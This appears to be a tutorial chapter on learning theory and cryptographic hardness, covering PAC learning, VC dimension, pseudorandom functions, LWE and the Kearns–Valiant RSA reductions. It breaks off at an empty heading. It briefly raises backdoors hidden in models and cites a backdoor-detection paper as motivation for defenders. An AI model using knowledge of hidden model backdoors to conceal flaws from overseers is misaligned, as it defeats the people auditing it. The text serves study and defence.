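# Cryptographic hardness, learnability and adversarial robustness

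## Learning problems and cryptographic assumptions

Computational learning theory is the mathematical study of what an algorithm can infer from examples, and how much data and computing time it needs. Cryptography is the study of tasks that are easy for someone who holds a secret key and infeasible for everyone else. A good cipher is a rule that its owner can evaluate quickly but an eavesdropper cannot work out, however many samples of its behaviour she collects. In learning theory, such a cipher is a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn, even with ample data. For this reason, Kearns, in *The Computational Complexity of Machine Learning*, describes learning and public-key cryptography as duals.

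The connection also matters for machine learning security. Engineers want classifiers that withstand deliberately altered inputs, and buyers want to know whether a supplier has planted a hidden flaw in a model. Both tasks require an algorithm to find out something about a function in limited time.

### Learning from examples

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) introduced the standard model of learning. An unknown function f, the target, gives every input a label, 0 or 1. Inputs are usually strings of n bits or lists of n real numbers. The learner is given the concept class, which is a set of functions that contains f, but not f itself. It can call an example oracle, which returns a fresh random input x from an unknown distribution D, together with the label f(x). After m calls, the learner outputs a predictor h, whose error is the probability that h(x) differs from f(x) on a new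 random input x from D.

An algorithm PAC ("probably approximately correct") learns the class if, for every target in the class, every distribution D and every α and δ between 0 and 1, it outputs, with probability at least 1−δ, a predictor with error at most α. The class is efficiently PAC learnable if some such algorithm runs in time polynomial in n, 1/α and 1/δ. The definition allows error α because some inputs are so rare that the learner may never see them, and failure probability δ because any random sample can be unrepresentative. Valiant's definition was narrower in some respects. It used a single parameter for both α and δ, gave the learner only positive random examples, and required it to output a member of the class that never wrongly answered 1. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, treats the version with α and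 δ as standard.

Conjunctions, rules that join conditions with "and", are easy to learn. Kearns illustrates them with animals and yes-or-no attributes, where a lion might be anything that is a mammal and is large and has claws and has four legs. The learner starts with an impossible rule that includes every attribute and its negation, then deletes each condition that some lion in the sample fails to meet. A lioness rules out "has a mane", a male rules out "has no mane", and any lion rules out "has wings". Every lion meets the conditions of the true rule, so the learner never deletes them, and the final rule never accepts a non-lion. Its only possible error is to reject a lion that fails an extra condition that every lion in the sample happened to meet.

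A short calculation shows how many examples this takes. A conjunction with error above α agrees with m independent examples with probability at most (1−α)^m, which is at most e^(−αm). There are about 3^n conjunctions, because each attribute can appear plainly, appear negated or be absent. The chance that any bad one survives the sample is therefore at most 3^n · e^(−αm), and setting this equal to δ gives

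m = (1/α) · (n ln 3 + ln(1/δ)).

With 100 attributes and α = δ = 0.01, about 11,500 examples are enough, although there are some 10^30 possible inputs.

### What counts as learnable

The same calculation works for any finite concept class, with the logarithm of the number of functions in place of n ln 3, provided that the learner can find a function in the class that fits the sample. (For infinite classes, the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class realises every possible labelling, plays the role of this logarithm.) Servedio points out that a polynomial number of examples suffices even for the class of all functions computed by polynomial-size circuits. But the obvious way to find a circuit that fits the examples is to try every circuit, which takes exponential time. The number of examples and the running time are thus separate requirements, and cryptographic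 hardness results concern classes for which a polynomial number of examples suffices but the computation is infeasible.

Whether learning is feasible can also depend on the form the answer must take. A proper learner must output a member of the concept class, while an improper learner may output any predictor that can be evaluated quickly. A 3-term DNF formula is a rule of the form "A or B or C", where A, B and C are conjunctions. Servedio shows that an efficient proper learner for these formulas could solve three-colouring, the problem of colouring a graph's vertices with three colours so that no edge joins two of the same colour. The proof turns each vertex into a positive example with a 0 in that vertex's position and 1s elsewhere, and each edge into a negative example with 0s in the positions of its two endpoints and 1s elsewhere. Some 3-term DNF formula fits all of these examples if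 and only if a valid colouring exists. Three-colouring is NP-complete, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, so an efficient proper learner almost certainly does not exist.

An improper learner avoids this problem. Multiplying out the brackets turns "A or B or C" into a conjunction of clauses, each an "or" of at most three attributes or negated attributes. There are only about (2n)³ possible clauses, so the learner can treat each one as a new attribute and run the lion algorithm on the longer list. Its output need not be a 3-term formula, but it predicts just as well, and Kearns considers a predictor's form secondary as long as the predictor is accurate and easy to evaluate. Someone breaking a cipher does not care about the form at all, so a hardness result must cover improper learners to be relevant to security.

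Valiant also considered a learner that can ask whether an input of its choosing is a positive example, using a routine he called ORACLE. Learning theorists now call this a membership query. Queries can make learning much faster, for example when the target depends on only k of its n input bits. According to Servedio, no known method for learning such a target from random examples under an arbitrary distribution is faster than brute force, which takes about n^k steps. With queries, the learner can start from two inputs with different labels and repeatedly query an input between them, each time halving the set of bits on which they differ. About log₂ n queries isolate a bit that matters, and learning the whole function takes time polynomial in n and 2^k.

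The PAC criterion requires the learner to succeed under every input distribution. A weaker requirement fixes one distribution, usually the uniform one, in which all n-bit strings are equally likely. Formulas that join polynomially many conjunctions with "or" can be learned under the uniform distribution in time n^O(log(n/α)), because a conjunction of t conditions holds with probability 2^(−t) and the learner can ignore the long ones. For arbitrary distributions, the fastest algorithm that Servedio reports is much slower, taking time exponential in roughly the cube root of n.

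A proof that learning is infeasible is strongest when it applies even to improper learners that can make membership queries and only need to succeed under the uniform distribution. The definitions so far assume noiseless labels. In the noisy, or agnostic, setting, the labels need not follow any function in the class, and the learner aims for an error at most α above that of the best function in the class.

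### What a cryptographic assumption says

No one has proved that any of the objects below exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Cryptographers therefore work from assumptions. Goldreich (2019) acknowledges in *On the Foundations of Cryptography* that the justification for the central assumption is the combined belief of hundreds or thousands of researchers.

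The assumptions have a common form, stated in terms of a security parameter n, roughly the length of the key. Honest users run algorithms whose time is some fixed and preferably small polynomial in n. The adversary may be any randomised algorithm that runs in polynomial time, however large the polynomial. The assumption is that every such adversary has only a negligible advantage over guessing in a specified game. "Negligible" means smaller than 1/p(n) for every polynomial p, once n is large enough. Goldreich chooses this threshold because an event this rare stays rare even if the adversary repeats the attempt polynomially many times.

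Her chances in the game are an average over random keys, so the assumption is one of average-case hardness. NP-completeness, by contrast, concerns the worst case. A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on some instances, but those instances could be so rare that no key generator would ever produce one. A cryptographer needs a quick procedure that produces hard instances nearly every time. Average-case hardness of this kind implies worst-case hardness, but nobody knows how to prove the converse in general. The distinction also matters in learning. The graph-colouring argument above rests on worst-case hardness and rules out only proper learners, whereas results that also rule out improper learners have relied on average-case assumptions, as Servedio explains.

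### Keys, ciphers and signatures

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert on random inputs. In its security game, a referee picks a random x and gives the adversary f(x). The adversary wins by finding any x′ with f(x′) = f(x). Multiplying two large random primes is the familiar candidate. If P equalled NP, one-way functions would not exist, because checking a proposed inverse takes a single evaluation of f.

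A pseudorandom function is a keyed function F_s that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random function by querying it without the key s. In the game that defines this property, a referee secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to answer the adversary's queries with F_s, for a random key s, or with a truly random function. The adversary can choose each query after seeing the previous answers, and she must guess which function she is querying. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali gave the construction that established this notion in *How to Construct Random Functions*. Alan Turing anticipated the idea in a remark that Bogdanov and Rosen use as an epigraph in *Pseudorandom Functions*. He had set up a small program on a Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next.

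In public-key encryption, a key generator produces a public key that anybody can use to encrypt and a private key that decrypts. In the security game, the adversary receives the public key and chooses two messages. The referee encrypts one of them at random, and the adversary must guess which. A stronger version of the game, security against chosen-ciphertext attack, also lets the adversary ask for decryptions of any ciphertext except the one the referee produced.

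A digital signature scheme reverses the roles of the keys, so that the private key signs messages and anyone can check the signatures with the public key. The adversary receives the public key and may ask for signatures on as many messages as she likes. She wins if she produces a valid signature on a message that the referee has not signed. When sender and receiver already share a key s, a pseudorandom function can authenticate messages more simply. As Bogdanov and Rosen describe, the sender attaches F_s(m) to the message m, and a forger would have to predict a value that looks random to her. But the receiver also knows s and can therefore forge messages, which a signature scheme prevents.

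### Learning with errors

The last of these objects is a learning problem already. In learning with errors (LWE) there is a modulus q and a random secret vector s of n numbers modulo q. Each sample is a random vector a together with

b = ⟨a,s⟩ + e mod q,

where ⟨a,s⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries and e is a small random error. With q = 17, s = (3, 5) and a = (4, 7), the exact sum is 47, which is 13 modulo 17, and the sample might show 14. In the search version of the game the adversary must recover s. In the decision version she must tell such samples from pairs in which b is uniformly random. Regev (2024), in *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography*, the revised text of a paper from 2005, proves the two versions equivalent for prime q of polynomial size.

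Without the errors, Gaussian elimination would recover s from about n equations. But elimination adds equations together, which also adds their errors. Regev works this out for q = 2, with each equation wrong with some fixed probability. Isolating one bit of s means summing on the order of n equations, and the resulting guess is right with probability only 1/2 + 2^(−Θ(n)). A polynomial number of equations is still enough to determine s, and exhaustive search would find it in time 2^O(n log n).

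Unlike most average-case assumptions, LWE is linked to worst-case hardness. Regev shows that an efficient algorithm for random LWE samples would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating two standard problems on every lattice (a regular grid of points in n dimensions). One of these problems asks for the length of the shortest nonzero vector. The proof needs errors with a standard deviation above 2√n, so it does not cover q = 2. Peikert later removed the quantum step for the shortest-vector problem, but this result requires either an exponentially large modulus or a less standard assumption about lattices.

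LWE leads directly to public-key encryption. In Regev's scheme the public key is a list of LWE samples. To encrypt a bit, the sender adds up a random subset of them and, if the bit is 1, shifts the right-hand side by about q/2. Anyone who knows s can subtract ⟨a,s⟩ and check whether the remainder is near 0 or q/2. To everyone else the list looks random, and therefore so does the ciphertext.

Public-key encryption in turn implies one-way functions. If an adversary could work back from the public key to random bits that produce it, she could rerun the key generator and obtain a private key. One-way functions exist if and only if pseudorandom functions do. Bogdanov and Rosen call this theorem remarkable because spotting any departure from randomness seems much easier than recovering a hidden secret. Digital signatures, too, exist if and only if one-way functions do. Goldreich's *On the Use of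 Complexity in Cryptography* describes one-way functions as necessary and sufficient for much of the field. Public-key encryption is the notable exception, since nobody knows how to build it from an arbitrary one-way function. A hardness result that needs only one-way functions therefore relies on a weaker, and therefore safer, assumption than one that needs public-key encryption or LWE.

### From secure objects to unlearnable classes

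Valiant observed in 1984 that an encryption function is not learnable if an adversary who may choose the messages still cannot find an algorithm that even approximates it. Bogdanov and Rosen add that every learning algorithm is a potential attack, and that its designers should try it on whichever candidate pseudorandom functions its concept class contains. The class of conjunctions contains no pseudorandom functions, because the lion algorithm would break them, while the class of all polynomial-size circuits contains all of them.

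Most of the classes that people want to learn lie between those extremes, and for these it takes work to establish when the security of a cryptographic object rules out an efficient learner. The same question arises for defences, because someone who trains a classifier to withstand altered inputs, or who searches a model for a backdoor (a change that alters its output on rare inputs), also has only polynomial time. Can cryptographic tools hide an attack from a defender who has all the data she needs?

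## VC dimension and the amount of data needed

A defender has "all the data she needs" when her examples rule out every bad predictor. For a finite concept class, the logarithm of the number of functions gives a sufficient number of examples, as the calculation for conjunctions showed. This bound is useless for infinite classes and higher than necessary for some finite ones. The VC dimension, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1971, works for both.

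### Shattering

A concept class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs with 0s and 1s, some function in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinite if the class shatters arbitrarily large sets. Finding one shattered set of size k proves that d is at least k, but proving that d equals k also requires showing that the class shatters no set of size k+1.

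The simplest case is a threshold function on the real line, which gives the label 1 to every number at or above some cut-off. With one point, the cut-off can go on either side, so both labels are possible. With two points, no cut-off gives 1 to the smaller and 0 to the larger, so d = 1. Intervals, which give 1 to the numbers between two endpoints, can contain both of two points, either one alone, or neither. They cannot contain the outer two of three points without the middle one, so d = 2.

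A halfspace assigns 1 to every point on one side of a flat boundary, which in the plane is a straight line. A line can cut off any subset of a triangle's corners, so halfspaces in the plane shatter three points. They cannot shatter four points. Either one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, and no line separates it from all three, or the points form a quadrilateral, and no line separates the ends of one diagonal from the ends of the other. Radon's theorem extends this to n dimensions: any n+2 points split into two groups that no flat boundary can separate. Halfspaces in n dimensions have VC dimension n+1.

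The VC dimension of a finite class F is at most log₂|F|, because shattering d inputs takes 2^d different functions. It can be far smaller. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses the class of functions on n-bit strings that output 1 on exactly one string. This class contains 2^n functions, but its VC dimension is 1 because none of them outputs 1 on two strings. The class of all functions on n-bit strings has the largest possible VC dimension, 2^n, because it shatters the entire input space.

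### Upper and lower bounds on examples

Any learner that outputs a function from the class consistent with its sample succeeds once the number of examples m is of order

(1/α) · (d log(1/α) + log(1/δ)).

*The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) credits this bound to Vapnik and to Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth. Proving it is difficult because an infinite class has infinitely many bad functions, so one cannot simply add up their chances of fitting the sample.

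The standard proof uses a second sample of m examples. A function with error above α that fits the first sample will probably make at least αm/2 mistakes on the second. If the 2m inputs are pooled and split at random into halves, the chance that all of those mistakes land in the second half is at most 2^(−αm/2). Functions that agree on the 2m inputs count only once, and by Sauer's lemma a class of VC dimension d can label these inputs in at most (2em/d)^d ways. This number grows polynomially in m, while 2^(−αm/2) shrinks exponentially, so their product falls below δ once m reaches the stated order.

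No learner can do much better. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) shows why with a construction that uses d+1 inputs that the class shatters. One input has probability 1−4α, and the other d share the remaining 4α equally. Coin tosses decide the target's labels on these d rare inputs, which is possible because the class shatters them. After d/(8α) examples, the learner has seen on average at most half of the rare inputs. Whatever it predicts on the rest, it is wrong half the time, so its expected error is at least 4α · ½ · ½ = α.

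Hanneke quotes lower bounds with explicit constants. For α up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100, a learner needs at least (d−1)/(32α) examples and also at least ((1−α)/α) · ln(1/δ). The second bound arises because the sample may miss a region of probability about α on which two candidate functions differ. Kearns proves a lower bound of the same form and emphasises that it holds even for algorithms with infinite computational resources and for predictors of any form. A class of infinite VC dimension therefore cannot be learned in any amount of time.

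The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of log(1/α), which took decades to remove. Hanneke did so with a majority vote among many consistent functions, each trained on a different, overlapping part of the sample. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, prove that three functions are enough, each consistent with one of three equal blocks of the sample. The majority vote need not belong to the concept class, so this learner is improper. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2022), in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal*, note that in general only improper learners reach the optimum. In the agnostic setting, the classical bound rises to order d/α². All of these bounds are polynomial in d and 1/α.

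### The Haussler–Littlestone–Warmuth bound

A learner sometimes needs only the label of one new input, not a predictor for all inputs. For this task, Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth found a strategy that uses m−1 random examples to predict the label of the next random input with error probability at most d/m. Christiano and colleagues build a backdoor detector on this bound, partly because it avoids the logarithmic factors.

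For example, suppose a learner of thresholds has seen m−1 labelled numbers and must label one more. If the new number lies above some number labelled 1 or below some number labelled 0, the answer is certain. If it falls in the gap between the two groups, the learner always answers 0. This is a mistake only if the new number is the smallest of the m numbers whose true label is 1. Since the m numbers come from the same distribution in random order, this happens with probability at most 1/m, which equals d/m because thresholds have VC dimension d = 1.

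For a general class, the strategy uses a graph whose vertices are the labellings of the m inputs that the class can realise. An edge joins two labellings that differ on a single input. If the m−1 known labels do not determine the last one, they fit exactly two vertices, which are joined by an edge. The learner has directed every edge in advance and predicts the label at this edge's head. *When are epsilon-nets small?* (2017) sketches the proof that this works. In a class of VC dimension d, one can always direct the edges so that at most d leave any vertex. The learner errs only when the edge leads away from the true labelling, which can happen for at most d of the m inputs. Each input is equally likely to be the one with the missing label, so the error is at most d/m. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is Near-Optimal for the Prediction Model of Learning* (2001) shows that this bound is optimal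 to within a factor that tends to 1.

The guarantee is an average over samples, so the error on some samples can be much larger. Markov's inequality shows that the error is below d/(mδ) with probability at least 1−δ, but for δ = 0.01 this bound is a hundred times weaker than d/m. Aden-Ali and colleagues prove that for many common classes, including intervals and halfspaces in two or more dimensions, some valid choices of edge directions do no better than this bound. The strategy can also be slow, because the number of vertices in the graph may be exponential in d.

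### Circuits of polynomial size

Counting descriptions bounds the VC dimension of the functions that a computer can evaluate quickly. If R bits are enough to describe any function in a class, the class has at most 2^R functions, so its VC dimension is at most R.

In a circuit with s gates on n input bits, let each gate combine two earlier signals. Describing a gate takes 4 bits for its type, since there are 16 functions of two bits, and about log₂(n+s) bits for each of its two sources. The VC dimension of the class of such circuits is therefore at most about s · (2 log₂(n+s) + 4), which is polynomial in n whenever s is. With 100 inputs and 10,000 gates, it is at most about 306,000. For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the finite-class bound then shows that about 4.2 million examples are enough, which is a large but feasible data set.

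Polynomially many examples therefore suffice for small circuits, as Servedio observes. There is little point in asking an efficient learner to go further, because classes without small circuits are never efficiently learnable, by a theorem of Schapire that Kearns cites. Even a learner that identified the target would not have time to write it down.

### A family with 128-bit keys

Consider a family of functions F_s, each of which takes a string and returns one bit, where the key s has 128 bits. The learner knows how to compute F_s from s and the input, but does not know s. There are at most 2^128 functions, so the VC dimension is at most 128. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the finite-class bound gives

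m = (ln 2^128 + ln 100)/0.05 = (88.7 + 4.6)/0.05 ≈ 1,870.

With probability at least 99%, every key that fits about 1,870 random examples predicts new labels with at most 5% error. The learner can therefore use any key that fits the examples, even if it isn't the true one.

For many families, even this number is more than needed. If functions with different keys are as unrelated as functions chosen at random, a wrong key matches m labels with probability 2^(−m). After 150 examples on distinct inputs, the expected number of wrong keys that match all the labels is 2^(128−150), or about one in four million, so the examples almost certainly determine the key.

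However, finding the key by trying every possibility may take 2^128 trials, about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tested a trillion keys a second would need about 10^19 years.

Whether there is a quicker way depends on the family and can't be inferred from the VC dimension. Suppose F_s(x) is the parity of the bits of x at the positions where s has a 1. This family also has 2^128 functions. Its VC dimension is exactly 128, because the labels of the 128 strings that contain a single 1 are the bits of the key, and the bound is again 1,870 examples. But each example is now a linear equation in the bits of s, and Gaussian elimination solves 1,870 of them in about 30 million bit operations, which takes a fraction of a second. If F is instead a pseudorandom function, its security means that no efficient learner has a comparable shortcut.

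### Enough data and enough time

A bounded VC dimension guarantees that a large enough sample contains the information needed to find a good predictor, but not that an efficient algorithm can find it. Kearns therefore settles the question of data first and then turns to computation. He reports that, for most natural classes on finite domains, an efficient learner that chooses from a given set of predictors exists if and only if an efficient algorithm can find a member of that set that fits the sample.

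An eavesdropper can fail for lack of data or lack of computation. Kearns compares public-key encryption with the one-time pad, in which two people share a long table of random bits and use each bit once to mask one bit of a message. The pad is secure against unlimited computation because earlier bits of the table carry no information about later ones. In terms of VC dimension, the class of possible tables shatters the set of all positions, so no sample short of the whole table is enough to determine the rest. A public-key system has a small decryption circuit, so a modest number of examples determines its behaviour. Kearns calls this learning problem "fair", and the system's security must come entirely from the difficulty of the computation.

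Using more examples can also reduce the computing time a learner needs. The 3-term DNF formulas have VC dimension of order n, so a learner with unlimited time needs a number of examples roughly proportional to n. The efficient improper learner needs on the order of n³ examples because it uses a longer list of attributes. Kearns knew of no polynomial-time algorithm for these formulas that used fewer.

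### Are the bounds too loose for neural networks?

For large neural networks, VC bounds are often so loose that they seem irrelevant. A network with a billion 16-bit weights takes 16 billion bits to describe, and the finite-class bound requires about 220 billion labelled examples to guarantee 5% error. Practitioners train large classifiers on far fewer. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, recall that deep networks can fit their training data almost perfectly even when the labels are random. A class that can fit every labelling of its training set shatters that set, so its VC dimension is at least the number of examples and the upper bound guarantees nothing. The same networks still predict well when the labels are real.

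The objection correctly identifies what VC dimension fails to explain. The upper bound covers every distribution, every target in the class and every consistent function, so it can greatly overstate how many examples one training method needs on photographs or text. The lower bound is also a worst-case result. It shows that some distribution requires on the order of d/α examples, but that distribution, which has one common input and many rare ones, need not resemble any real data set.

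Cryptographic hardness results use the bound only to show that polynomially many examples are enough, so that a learner's failure cannot come from a shortage of data. The bound does not need to be tight for this. For the keyed family, 150 examples probably determine the key, rather than the 1,870 given by the bound, but this smaller requirement does not make the key easier to find.

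## How a cryptographic primitive makes a learning problem hard

A cryptographic primitive is a basic secure object, such as a pseudorandom function or a public-key encryption scheme. To prove that a primitive makes a concept class hard to learn, one argues by contradiction. If the class had an efficient learner, an attacker could feed it labelled examples and use the predictor it outputs to win the primitive's security game. No efficient attacker can win that game if the primitive is secure, so no efficient learner exists. The two oldest proofs of this kind start from pseudorandom functions and from public-key encryption.

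### From a learner to a distinguisher

Servedio credits Valiant with noticing, in 1984, that the pseudorandom functions of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali are hard to learn. Let F_s be such a function, mapping an n-bit string to one bit. In the security game, the attacker queries a function f, which is either F_s or a truly random function whose label on each input is a separate coin toss. Suppose some efficient learner reaches 90% accuracy on every F_s. The attacker then proceeds as follows.

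1. She starts the learner. Whenever it calls for a random example, she draws a random input x, queries f and hands over the pair (x, f(x)).
2. When the learner stops, she keeps its predictor h.
3. She draws one more random input x, queries f on it and compares the answer with h(x).
4. If the two agree, she guesses that f is the keyed function. If they differ, she guesses that f is random.

When f is F_s, the predictor h is right on the fresh input with probability about 0.9. When f is truly random, its value on the fresh input is independent of everything the learner has seen, so h is right with probability 1/2, unless the fresh input repeats an earlier one. With 128-bit inputs and a million examples, the chance of a repeat is about 3 × 10^(−33). The attacker therefore guesses "keyed" with probability about 0.9 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, an advantage of about 0.4. Her running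 time is little more than the learner's, and a secure pseudorandom function allows only a negligible advantage, so it has no such learner.

The same attack works with learners that have more power or easier goals. If the learner makes membership queries, the attacker forwards them to f, since the game already lets her query any input. The learner can make only polynomially many of the 2^n possible queries, so it almost certainly hasn't queried the fresh input. The attacker draws all her own inputs uniformly, so the learner only has to work under the uniform distribution. Because the key is random, the learner also doesn't have to succeed for every key. *Quantum hardness of learning shallow classical circuits* (2019) uses the same attack with a quantum learner. The attacker then needs quantum access to f too, so the conclusion requires a function that is secure against quantum queries.

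Accuracy barely above chance is also enough. If the predictor h is right 51% of the time, a single test gives an advantage of only 0.01. But the attacker can test h on 40,000 fresh inputs and guess "keyed" if h is right on more than 50.5% of them. The measured accuracy then has a standard deviation of a quarter of a percentage point, so she guesses wrongly in about 2% of games. In general, if a learner has accuracy 1/2 + 1/p(n) for some polynomial p, the attacker needs on the order of p(n)² tests, which is still polynomial. Learning theorists call this a weak learner.

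Finally, the attacker only evaluates h, so h may be a formula, a neural network or any other program that runs in polynomial time. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, call this kind of hardness representation-independent. They contrast it with results such as the graph-colouring argument for 3-term DNF formulas, which no longer apply if the learner can express its answer in another form.

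If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom functions that small circuits can compute. Under this assumption, therefore, no efficient algorithm can learn the class of polynomial-size circuits, even weakly and improperly, with membership queries and under the uniform distribution.

The assumption is also close to necessary. Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton proved that if one-way functions don't exist, random targets can be learned efficiently on average, provided that an efficient algorithm can sample the inputs. Blanc, Koch and colleagues recount this result in *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025). *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) gives a partial converse for particular classes, showing that if pseudorandom functions don't exist, there are learning circuits of subexponential size. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026),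 in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, survey related results in which an algorithm that separates structured objects from random ones is enough to construct a learner.

### Decryption as a learning problem

Polynomial-size circuits can compute almost anything that a computer can compute quickly, so it is not surprising that they are hard to learn. Researchers in the 1980s were trying to learn much weaker classes, such as Boolean formulas and finite automata. Kearns and Valiant looked for the simplest functions that cryptography makes unlearnable and found them among decryption functions.

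In public-key encryption, an attacker can pick a bit b, encrypt it with the public key to get a ciphertext c, and record the pair (c, b), which is a correctly labelled example of the decryption function. She can make as many examples as she likes without the private key and give them to a learner. If the learner succeeds, its predictor decrypts new ciphertexts, and the scheme is broken. The decryption algorithm with the private key built in is a small circuit, so a polynomial number of examples contains enough information to learn it, and if the scheme is secure, the obstacle must be computation.

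For schemes that encrypt n-bit messages, Kearns and Valiant run the learner once for each bit of the message. Suppose that every efficient attacker fails to recover a random message with probability at least 1/p(n). If each of the n predictors has error below 1/(n·p(n)), the chance that any of them is wrong is below 1/p(n), which contradicts the assumption. So even if attackers can read most messages, no efficient algorithm can learn decryption to high accuracy, as long as attackers cannot read nearly all of them. *Distributional PAC-Learning from Nisan's Natural Proofs* (2023) shows that a learner breaks the scheme even if it succeeds only on average over the decryption keys.

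### Discrete cube roots

Kearns and Valiant worked with the RSA cryptosystem, in which encryption raises a number to a public power. Servedio presents a version in which the power is always 3. Let p and q be large random primes that both leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, and let N = pq. Anyone who knows N can encrypt a number x as

y = x³ mod N.

The condition on the primes ensures that different numbers have different cubes. (Modulo 7, which leaves remainder 1, the cubes of 1, 2 and 4 are all 1.) To decrypt, the owner of the key raises y to the power

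d = (2(p−1)(q−1) + 1)/3.

This recovers x because 3d is one more than a multiple of (p−1)(q−1), and any x that shares no factor with N gives 1 when raised to the power (p−1)(q−1) modulo N. Someone who knows p and q can compute d quickly. The discrete cube root assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm, given only N and a random y, finds the cube root of y modulo N with probability at least 1/r(n) for any polynomial r.

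For example, let p = 5 and q = 11, so that N = 55, (p−1)(q−1) = 40 and d = 81/3 = 27. The cube of 7 is 343, which is 13 modulo 55, so 7 encrypts to 13. To decrypt 13, the owner needs 13^27 modulo 55. Repeated squaring gives

13, 13² ≡ 4, 13⁴ ≡ 16, 13⁸ ≡ 36, 13¹⁶ ≡ 31 (mod 55).

Since 27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16, she multiplies the first, second, fourth and fifth of these numbers:

13 · 4 · 36 · 31 ≡ 7 (mod 55).

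An attacker who doesn't know the secret exponent 27 can still make labeled examples. She cubes 7 modulo 55 to get 13, so she knows that 13 decrypts to 7. Cubing 2 gives 8, so 8 decrypts to 2. A concept class needs labels of 0 or 1, so she labels each ciphertext with the last binary digit of its decryption. The ciphertext 13 gets the label 1 because 7 is odd, and 8 gets the label 0 because 2 is even.

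Anyone who can predict the last bit of an encrypted number from its ciphertext can recover the whole number. Multiplying the ciphertext 13 by 8, the cube of 2, gives 104 ≡ 49 (mod 55), which is the encryption of 14, twice the original number. If doubling had carried the number past 55, subtracting 55 would have left an odd result. The last bit of 14 is 0, so the doubled number is below 55 and the original is below 27.5. Each further doubling halves the remaining range, so about n predictions locate the number exactly for an n-bit N.

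This simple search requires a predictor that is always right. Alexi and colleagues proved that any efficient method that predicts the last bit with probability 1/2 + 1/p(n) gives an efficient method for recovering the whole number. Kearns and Valiant use this much stronger result for RSA to rule out weak learners as well as accurate ones.

### Repeated squares as input

So far the hard class has circuits that can raise numbers to large powers modulo N. These circuits must be deep, where depth is the largest number of gates on any path from input to output. Each square in the list above depends on the one before, so a 2,048-bit N requires about 2,000 squarings in succession. It is not obvious that small Boolean formulas, which are circuits in which every gate feeds only one other gate, can do this. Copying the shared parts turns any circuit into a formula, but a circuit of depth k may need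 2^k copies of its inputs, so the formula may be exponentially large when k is proportional to n.

Kearns and Valiant avoid the problem by changing the input. Instead of the ciphertext 13, the learner receives the list (13, 4, 16, 36, 31), with the label 1. Instead of 8, it receives (8, 9, 26, 16, 36), with the label 0. The attacker can compute these lists from the ciphertext and N, without the key, so they add no information, and a learner for the new problem is still an attack on the cipher. Servedio quotes Dana Angluin's description of the computation moved into the input as "computationally onerous but cryptographically irrelevant".

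The target function is now much simpler. For the key 27, its circuit selects the first, second, fourth and fifth numbers, multiplies them modulo N and outputs the last bit of the product. The selection requires only fixed wiring. Multiplying the numbers in pairs, then the products in pairs, takes about log n rounds of depth about log n each, for a total depth of about log² n. Beame, Cook and Hoover had found a method that reduces this to order log n. A circuit of depth c·log₂ n can be rewritten as a formula with at most 2^(c·log₂ n) = n^c inputs, so the formula has polynomial size. An efficient learner for polynomial-size Boolean formulas would therefore break the cipher.

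Including the list of squares makes the input longer. In Kearns and Valiant's RSA construction, each example contains this list, N and the public power, about 4.2 million bits in total with 1,024-bit primes. This is roughly the square of the original length, so a polynomial-time learner for the new problem still gives a polynomial-time attack. The construction also makes the gap between the data and the computation needed for learning as wide as possible. Every example includes N, so a learner with unlimited time could factor N after seeing one example and know the target exactly.

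The same method works for recognising quadratic residues, which are numbers that are squares modulo N, and for factoring Blum integers, which are products of two primes that both leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. The version based on Blum integers has the firmest foundation, because a weak learner for the resulting class would yield an efficient factoring algorithm. In the version based on cube roots and RSA, a fast factoring algorithm would break the cipher, but nobody has proved that breaking the cipher requires one.

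### Threshold circuits and finite automata

If a class of functions is hard to learn, so is any class that can express those functions. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least t of its inputs are 1, and Kearns and Valiant regard circuits of such gates as simplified neural networks. Earlier work had shown that threshold circuits of constant depth, meaning a fixed number of layers, can multiply long lists of numbers. Each of the three decryption functions, with the repeated squares as input, therefore has a polynomial-size threshold circuit of constant depth, so the class of such circuits is hard to learn under the same assumptions.

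For finite automata the argument needs one more step. A deterministic finite automaton reads a string once, from left to right, and its only memory is its current state. A formula may use the same input bit in many places, but an automaton cannot go back to reread it. Pitt and Warmuth solved this by replacing each input x with a long string of many copies of x. Evaluating a formula takes only about log n bits of working memory, few enough for the states of a polynomial-size automaton to record. When the evaluation needs a bit that has already passed, the automaton reads on to the next copy. A learner for automata therefore yields a learner for formulas, and so an attack on the cipher.

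These results settled questions that NP-hardness had left open. Pitt and Warmuth had shown that, for any fixed k, no efficient learner can learn automata of size n by outputting automata of size at most n^k, unless randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve every NP problem. Their result applies only to learners that output automata, whereas the cryptographic assumptions rule out efficient learners with any form of output. For Boolean formulas and constant-depth threshold circuits, Kearns and Valiant knew of no NP-hardness result, even for proper learners that must reach high accuracy.

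### Membership queries and chosen-ciphertext attacks

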